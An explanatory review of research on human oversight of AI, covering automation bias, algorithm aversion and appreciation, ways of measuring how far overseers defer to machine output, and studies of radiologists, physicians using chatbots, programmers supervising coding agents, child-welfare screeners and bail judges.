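# Why people hand judgment to machines, and what it does to human oversight of AI

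## What an overseer does and how deference is measured

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the overseer, the job of checking what an AI system produces and the power to reject or change it. The European Union's AI Act requires an overseer for every system it classes as high-risk. Oversight of machines is older than AI, since people have long watched over automatic equipment in cockpits and power stations. Its main weakness, also older than AI, is that overseers often accept the machine's output with little scrutiny. Scrutiny is the effort an overseer puts into finding out whether an output is right before accepting it.

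*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital where software checks CT scans of patients' heads for bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A front-line radiologist looks at the images and the highlights and decides what to report. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance. The front-line radiologist is both a user who wants a diagnosis and an overseer who has to notice when the software is wrong, and can easily do the first job and believe they have also done the second.

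### Advice, delegation and supervision

The hospital could treat the software as an adviser. The radiologist then forms a view of the scan, looks at the score and makes the decision. It could also delegate, so that scans with a very low score go out as clear and no radiologist opens them. Someone still made a choice, but it was the choice to delegate, made before any particular patient came in. Or the hospital could let the software write and send reports by itself, while a radiologist watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Coding agents already work this way. A programmer states a goal, and the agent plans the change, edits the files, runs the tests and returns the finished work.

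*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy that sorts cases by how closely a person watches the machine. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The taxonomy is useful for designing a workflow, but who makes the decision matters more for the psychology, because a person who hands a choice to a machine may have different motives from one who fails to correct the machine's choice.

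Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies in which an AI advises a person. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The overseer of an agent usually has no first answer to revise, so applying these results to agents requires some care.

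### Catching errors and keeping someone responsible

Oversight aims to catch errors before they do harm and to make sure that a person answers for the decision. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight only by the first aim, so they consider it effective if harms become rarer and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), includes both aims. It considers oversight effective when human involvement improves outcomes, and it lists the accountability of decisions among those outcomes.

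On one influential account, the two aims go together. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including attention), and the intention to do the job properly. In their view, the first three also make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who can prevent the harm is therefore responsible for preventing it.

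A design can serve one aim at the expense of the other. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which the drone ran into trouble, and then had seven seconds to choose an action. Some could pick any of six actions. For the others, an AI system had greyed out options as unsafe and left four, two or one. People with a single option chose faster and made better decisions. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the last flight, which the experimenters had rigged so that every action failed. People with two, four or six options did not differ detectably in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

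The gain in accuracy is almost automatic, because the simulated AI always left the correct action open until that final flight, so it is no evidence that narrowing the choice helps when the AI is fallible. The drop in responsibility is more informative, although it comes from novices rating themselves after a simulation with nothing at stake. Responsibility can also increase without errors becoming easier to catch, as when an organisation puts a person's name on decisions that the person had no real chance to correct but can now be blamed for.

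"Responsible" has several meanings here. Suppose the radiologist accepts a low score and misses a bleed. Felt responsibility is how responsible the radiologist believes they are for the outcome. Assigned blame is how responsible other people, employers or courts hold the radiologist to be. Legal liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to compensate or accept a penalty, and it may fall on the hospital or the manufacturer even while colleagues blame the radiologist. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their moral definition into the law, where definitions vary by field and country. Lawmakers can also separate payment from blame. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* uses the arrival of medical AI to argue for schemes that pay injured patients without first finding who was at fault. Accountability, which acts before the decision is made, is the expectation of having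 to justify that decision to someone who can reward or sanction it.

### Automation bias, and when deference is sensible

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The AI Act names it, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They also think the Act's one-line definition, a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs, oversimplifies decades of research.

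Researchers divide the errors this bias causes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the overseer follows a wrong recommendation, for example by accepting a highlight on healthy tissue, which leads to needless treatment. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because no alert appeared.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Every case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases, checking software flagged that drug, and in others there was no checking software. In the rest, the software missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students had a drug reference and instructions to double-check.

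With the faulty software, students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of cases (an omission) and withheld the safe one in 64.3% (a commission). Without software, they missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases and withheld a safe one in 7.4%. The faulty software therefore accounts for about 29 percentage points of the omissions and 57 points of the commissions. The other omissions reflect how hard the task was for students. Without the unaided comparison, researchers would have attributed all the omissions to automation bias. When the software worked, omissions fell to 8.3%, which is why hospitals want it.

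That last figure is also why deference is often reasonable. Suppose software reads 95 in 100 scans correctly and a radiologist working alone reads 90 correctly, where each scan needs a yes-or-no answer and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 14 scans in 100, and the software will be right in 9.5 of those, or roughly two out of three. A radiologist who always insisted on their own reading would therefore make the results worse. Overriding the software helps only when there is some further clue that this particular output is wrong, and whether it is worth looking for clues depends on the stakes, the error rate and the effort required.

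In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked more when a task mattered and less once a system had done well for a while. Sterz and colleagues call it rational to turn attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, but add that a long run without bad consequences can make people careless. From the outside, a sensible decision to check less looks the same as carelessness until something goes wrong. Low scrutiny is therefore a fault only when it lets through errors the overseer was there to stop.

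### Measuring deference

Asking people how much they trust a system is not enough to predict how they will act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A person may follow a tool they distrust because they have a long queue of work to get through.

For numerical judgments the standard measure of reliance is weight of advice:

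weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 60, receives advice of 80 and settles on 75 has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) applied this measure to guesses of apartment prices but used absolute values in the numerator and denominator, which hides the direction of the change. Someone who drops from 60 to 45 after advice of 80 also scores 0.75, whereas the signed formula gives −0.75. Neither version works when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

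Experimenters often give two groups the same advice, telling one group that it comes from a machine and the other that it comes from a person. Giving more weight to the advice when it is attributed to a machine is called algorithm appreciation. The opposite tendency, preferring human judgment even when the machine does as well or better, is called algorithm aversion.

An average of this measure can hide differences between people that an overseer's employer would want to know about. A mean near one half can arise because everyone moves about halfway toward the advice, or because half the people follow it fully and the rest ignore it. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a mean weight of 0.41 across all participants and 0.51 among the roughly four fifths who changed their portfolio at all.

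Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. For right-or-wrong answers, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases by who was right at first and what the person then did. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the original answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Cases where both gave the same answer are excluded because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, agreement doesn't show whether the person followed the AI or reached the same answer alone.

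Most workplaces never record the overseer's own answer before the overseer sees the machine's. They can record the override rate, the share of outputs that the overseer rejects or changes, but it has to be counted separately for right and wrong outputs. If the software gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, three overseers who each reject 29 outputs have the same overall override rate, even if they catch different numbers of the errors.

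| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) | Errors let through | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 (20%) | 19 (2%) | 40 | 97.1% |
| Ben | 29 (58%) | 0 (0%) | 21 | 97.1% |
| Cleo | 1 (2%) | 28 (2.9%) | 49 | 97.1% |

A manager who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell Ana, Ben and Cleo apart, even though Ben catches more than half the errors and Cleo's rejections are no better than random. If each of Ana's rejections turns a wrong result into a right one or a right result into a wrong one, the hospital ends up with 941 correct results, compared with 950 if nobody checked. Her work may still be worthwhile despite the lower accuracy, since a missed bleed can do far more harm than a false alarm.

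Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. The approach separates how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how readily the overseer overrides outputs in general. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(override rate for wrong outputs) − z(override rate for right outputs), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For Ana it is −0.84 − (−2.05), or about 1.2. On the standard assumptions, a colleague with the same d′ who overrides more readily could catch 25 of the 50 errors, but would also override about 107 right outputs.

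Measuring deference this way requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many real decisions nobody can establish the true answer, which makes automation bias hard to prove in law. Errors are also scarce when a system is good. Ana's 20% is based on only 50 wrong outputs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 11% to 33%. Researchers get around both problems by planting errors themselves.

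Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 programmers who supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence of scrutiny. Time spent was a better sign. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

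### Why overseers might stop checking

An overseer may have a low override rate for wrong outputs because they cannot recognise the errors, or because they could but never looked. Even d′ does not separate these cases, because skipping the check lowers it just as lack of skill does. These measures therefore do not show why overseers stop checking, which is the question that matters most for anyone designing oversight. Overseers may not want to be responsible for the decision, they may no longer be able to judge it, or they may have other reasons.

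The first possibility is responsibility offloading, which means handing over a decision, or following advice, in order to be or feel less responsible for the outcome. One motive could be anticipated regret, the expectation of blaming oneself if the choice turns out badly. The second possibility includes deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work, as well as cases where the overseer never had the ability. Effort is the most mundane of the other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work.

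The coding study's results suggest more than one cause. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, which suggests that ability matters, though those groups had only seven and six members. One person interviewed beforehand said of their own lapses, "It is more of a discipline problem." Neither finding shows anyone trying to avoid responsibility for a decision. Testing for that would require changing who takes the blame, keeping the task and the overseer's skill the same, and measuring whether people check more carefully.

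## When people prefer a machine's judgment

Overseers usually have an opinion of a system before they see its output, which gives them a reason to accept its answers if they think it is better than they are, or to override them if they distrust it. Psychologists study these opinions by asking people to choose between a human's judgment and a machine's, or by measuring how far people shift their answers towards advice from each. Two papers, from 2015 and 2019, reached seemingly opposite findings.

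### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

This research began with the question of why people refuse to use formulas that predict better than they do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical forecasts were more accurate. In 2000 a pooled analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms were about 10% more accurate on average. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

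In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each student had ranked among classmates. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out. Another watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for all ten of the next students. The bonus paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

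The model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, yet those who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the human and the model perform, and the model did better for 610 of them. Even so, people who saw both were among the least likely to bet on the model.

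Seeing the model's mistakes reduced people's confidence in it more than seeing their own mistakes reduced their confidence in themselves. In the admissions task, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. People's confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, larger errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Unrealistic expectations of the model may have contributed. In the largest airline experiment, people with no practice expected it to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only 6.

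The effect was not always large. In the same experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Of those who had seen it make mistakes, 55% still chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

### Identical advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, kept the advice constant and changed only its label. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and let them guess again. Some participants read that the figure was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first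 guess to the advice when it was labeled as an algorithm's, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from people.

People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how one stranger would rate another as a romantic prospect (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the romantic result, and on average they wrongly predicted that human advice would get more weight.

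The preference was weaker when people chose between the machine's judgment and their own. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 experiments but showed nobody the model's record. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% of the other group chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's. Some of the apparent distrust of machines in earlier research may therefore have been attachment to one's own opinion.

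The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nobody in the 2019 experiments saw the algorithm err, and people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model err preferred it or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which it had not claimed. Oversight depends a lot on whether people see the errors. An overseer who rarely checks a system will rarely see it err, and so can keep a higher opinion of it than it deserves.

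Algorithm appreciation is also a relative measure, so people who show it can still use the machine too little. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1, but they gave the person's 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

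### Professionals who discount all advice

Logg and colleagues also compared 70 professionals who worked on US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs, with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, which concerned Tesla's electric car deliveries, government sanctions over cyber attacks or espionage, and the United Kingdom's exit from the European Union. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, so they seem to have been confident in their own judgment more than averse to machines.

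To measure accuracy, the experimenters used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is:

Brier score = 2 × (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. The public and the professionals scored about the same when both received human advice, but the public did better when both received algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithmic advice.

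That loss of accuracy was measured on only three forecasts, and the quality of the advice varied. The advice put the chance of the Tesla event at 20%, and the event did not happen, which gave an excellent score of 0.08. The United Kingdom advice scored 0.42. The advice put the chance of the sanctions at 12%, but they came on 29 December, which gave a score of 1.55. The average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. The advice could still have helped people whose first guesses were further off. The experiment is good evidence that these professionals discounted advice, but weaker evidence that doing so makes professionals in general less accurate.

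### Capability and personal treatment

By 2025 there were enough experiments to compare people's reactions across tasks. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between people's responses to AI and to humans divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means people favoured the AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

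Under the capability–personalization framework, people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Diagnosing skin cancer doesn't, because patients want someone to consider their particular case even if the AI is as accurate as a doctor. Running an experiment with human participants doesn't either, because people don't think AI is more capable than humans at it.

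The average effect was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 everywhere else. In supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues give a figure for each combination after removing eight outliers. The last column shows the range in which the effects from about 80% of new studies of that kind should fall.

| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as needed | Average effect (d) | Range for 80% of new studies |
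|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The direction of the averages is more reliable than their size. When Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the median ratings instead, the bottom row moved to −0.70, but every sign stayed the same. They also sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, and neither quality significantly predicted appreciation. One weakness is that a panel of coders supplied the ratings of capability and personal treatment for 93 kinds of decision. The pattern therefore links tasks to preferences, but does not show that a participant's belief about the machine caused their choice.

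Appreciation of AI was stronger in people's questionnaire answers than in their behaviour. A survey of radiologists who admire their software would therefore probably overstate how closely they follow it.

### Resistance across contexts, methods and years

A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), focused on consumers. It combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found mild resistance to AI on average (d = −0.21). In its published statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, the effect was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and close to zero (−0.05) when its autonomy was limited. Resistance was strong in law and public safety (−0.45) and slight in operations and management (−0.12).

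People's preference also depends on which human the AI is compared with. AI scored −0.27 against a human expert and 0.01 against a non-expert. About four fifths of the results used an expert, whereas Logg and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary participants. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement between the two traditions. The findings on robots are still hard to reconcile. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest resistance to them (−0.83, from only 13 results), while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation, where it occurs, is stronger for robots than for software.

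Resistance has weakened over time, averaging −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Judgments of the AI's competence went from −0.31 to 0.02, which is effectively no resistance. Feelings about AI and behaviour towards it stayed negative, at −0.17 and −0.19. But the most recent studies in the analysis date from 2023, and those in Qin's from 2022, so neither provides much evidence about people who use a chatbot every day.

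Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that resistance shrinks as experiments come closer to real life, but their individual comparisons support this only weakly. Resistance was lower when participants had money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but both differences could be due to chance. It was slightly higher in field settings. There was a clearer difference between experiments in which each participant judged both the human and the machine (−0.38) and those in which each judged only one (−0.19). Most overseers see only the machine's answer, so experiments that make people compare the two directly may exaggerate how much resistance to expect at work.

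### Advice from chatbots

Newer work with chatbots fits the older pattern in some respects. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024, revised February 2026) asked students to estimate how much of a news article a person had written and how much GPT-2, an early language model, had generated. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other students and could revise their own. They relied more on ChatGPT. In an additional experiment, students who saw linguists' estimates relied on them more than other students relied on ChatGPT, but less than students in the main experiment had relied on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki attribute this result to changing beliefs about how well AI detects AI. Accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and the students used it. ChatGPT was running GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones, so the preference did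 not depend on current performance.

People still tended to prefer a human for health advice. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants read advice about eating eggs or about chest discomfort and rated its credibility from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.53 for a human nurse, 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an AI nurse. Participants were also more willing to follow the human nurse's advice.

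Seeing a chatbot's answers can reduce this reluctance. Knowledge at Wharton reports on studies from 2023 and 2025 by Meincke and Terwiesch, in which the preference for a human answer fell sharply once people saw the quality of the AI's. Seeing the machine at work had the opposite effect in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments. One likely reason is that his participants saw the true result after every forecast. A chatbot's reply usually comes without the right answer beside it, so readers notice its fluency and helpfulness more easily than its errors.

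### From preference to oversight

None of the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg and their colleagues asked people to look for errors. Someone guessing a stranger's weight had nothing to check the advice against, and it was sensible to move towards a nearly perfect estimate. In the 2015 admissions task, participants decided once who would make all ten forecasts, which is delegation, so they could not reject individual bad ones. Their choices show how willing they were to rely on the model in general, but not whether they could tell its good forecasts from its bad ones.

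Much of the preference comes from a belief that the machine is competent, and people can act on that belief without wanting to escape responsibility. In the airline task, Logg's participants rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.76 out of 5 and in the human estimate at 2.69. In the 2015 experiments, lower confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the move away from it. Zehnle and colleagues found resistance of −0.53 when researchers told people that the AI performed worse than humans, compared with −0.11 when they said it performed better. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang covering more than 119,000 people, also lists capability among the characteristics that drive acceptance of AI.

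A general urge to hand decisions to machines should be easiest to see when people consider the human and the machine equally good, since competence then gives no reason to choose either. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people in this case chose the human. This is only weak evidence against such an urge. The stakes were a few dollars, nobody would be blamed, and in most of the experiments the human was the participant, so attachment to one's own opinion could have produced the same result. Some people may also prefer a human adviser because a human can share responsibility.

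Being able to change a machine's output can make people more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the three researchers who wrote the 2015 paper, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Tse and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Fu and Hanaki, found that giving people more freedom over the final decision can lead them to rely too much on an algorithm, even one that performs badly. Every overseer has some of this power. Employers and lawmakers grant it so that overseers will correct the machine, but it may also make overseers more comfortable accepting its output.

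## How checking fails once a machine has answered

An overseer checks a system's outputs one at a time, whatever they think of the system in general. Each check takes four steps. The overseer notices that the output might be wrong, gathers evidence that does not come from the machine, compares that evidence with the output, and rejects the output if the two conflict. An error gets through if any step fails. Someone who manages each step 80% of the time catches about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who always manages three of the steps but manages the other only 41% of the time catches the same share, but needs different help.

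### From noticing to rejecting

Noticing is hard because a wrong output usually looks much like a right one, and most outputs are right. How long a check is worth depends on how likely an error is:

time worth spending = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × time the error would cost

Suppose one output in 100 is wrong, a check finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through takes ten hours to repair. A check is then worth doing if it takes less than three minutes. If the system improves to one error in 1,000, that limit falls to 18 seconds. But overseers have to judge the chance of an error from the outputs they have seen, and a run of good ones can make errors seem rarer than they are.

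*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

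Trust built up over the first ten images is only one possible explanation. The radiologists always had the evidence in front of them, so anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first answer one sees, may have distorted how they compared it with the suggestion. An anchored radiologist reads an ambiguous shadow the way the suggestion implies. Part of the drop may also come from right suggestions raising accuracy, not only from wrong ones lowering it. The tool was also wrong on 12 of 40 images, and few clinics would keep one that erred so often.

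In many jobs, people have to look elsewhere for the evidence to check a machine's answer, and that takes effort. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues developed the concept of automation bias by studying this problem with pilots in cockpits and flight simulators. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises their finding that pilots tended to use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. Other research reviewed in the paper suggests that time pressure and complex tasks strengthen this tendency, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it. Some researchers now use the term "cognitive surrender" when chatbot users similarly adopt an answer without working through the problem.

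The evidence an overseer gathers may not be independent of the machine being checked. A radiologist who examines only the regions the software highlighted will miss whatever the software missed. A programmer who runs only the tests a coding agent wrote has the same problem, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably have written tests for the wrong thing.

Some outputs cannot be checked conclusively when a person has to act on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the true answer, from forecasts of what people will do. A judge who disagrees with a defendant's risk score cannot know that day whether the score is wrong. Most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks and most research on algorithm aversion has used forecasts, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the apparent conflict between their findings.

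An overseer who has found a conflict may still accept the output, because rejecting it can mean redoing the work, asking a supervisor to sign off or holding up colleagues. An overseer who is unsure of their doubts may also decide that the machine is probably right.

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who have studied the weaknesses of chatbots check their answers well. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The training covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

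In an experiment between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 physicians, picked at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 could see the original recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors.

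Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They scored the participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. A second measure was whether the participant's top diagnosis was correct.

| Measure | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
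| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right diagnosis as top choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted drop in the reasoning score was about 28 points on the cases with errors. On the same assumption, physicians in the group with planted errors still put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of those cases. Some of them must have recognized that the advice was wrong, and others never opened it, but we can't tell from these averages how many did each.

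All the participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from faulty advice. Every group also had a chatbot, so it is unclear whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did include an unaided comparison, and participants clearly did worse with faulty software than without software.

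In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection. They argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result may not be specific to automation. A confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The trial could not rule this out, because it measured automation bias by the gap in scores. In its registration, as listed by the trial database Veeva, a larger gap counts as a sign of stronger automation bias.

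The objection seems right. Answering it would take a third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name, much as Logg and colleagues gave identical advice under two labels. Without that group, the trial supports only the narrower claim that wrong advice from a chatbot lowers the performance of trained physicians who are free to ignore it. The harm to a patient is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because teaching doctors to distrust machines will achieve little if their difficulty is with confident advice from any source. The same team has since tried a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

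Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The trial's researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched the physicians' own, and this comparison did not test what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

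### Caseworkers and judges who override scores

A technical fault in Pennsylvania created a test that would have been unethical to run as an experiment. Workers on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

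The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong, partly because database queries were mistakenly returning zeros. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too high or much too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

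The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls, but chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. They also often overrode it, investigating only 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags and somewhat under 34% of the right ones, a real but not large difference.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The visits that followed suggest they had good reasons. Social workers who went to the homes opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

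De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations but could not test them separately. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the underlying records, which still held the correct information. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and workers hired later might not do so well. The tool also displayed a number without its inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

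Many of these workers may never have suspected the score. Among cases that should have had a mandatory flag, they investigated about the same share whatever number the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers who doubted a low score would produce that pattern, but so would workers who decided from the call and the records and paid the score little attention. The second group would protect children from a faulty score without needing to notice the error. Forming an independent view first may be a more dependable safeguard than hoping people will sense which outputs are wrong.

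The study mainly judged answers against the tool's own corrected score, so it shows that workers could recover from bad inputs. Improving on a tool that works properly is harder, and bail judges in the United States have mostly failed to do it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

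These judges were quite willing to overrule the algorithm. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. They also had information the algorithm lacked, including details of the charges and the defendant's mental health, but most of them could not weigh it well. The review *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or with violent charges against an adult. This suggests they were better at picking out the facts that mattered, although the sample had only 62 judges.

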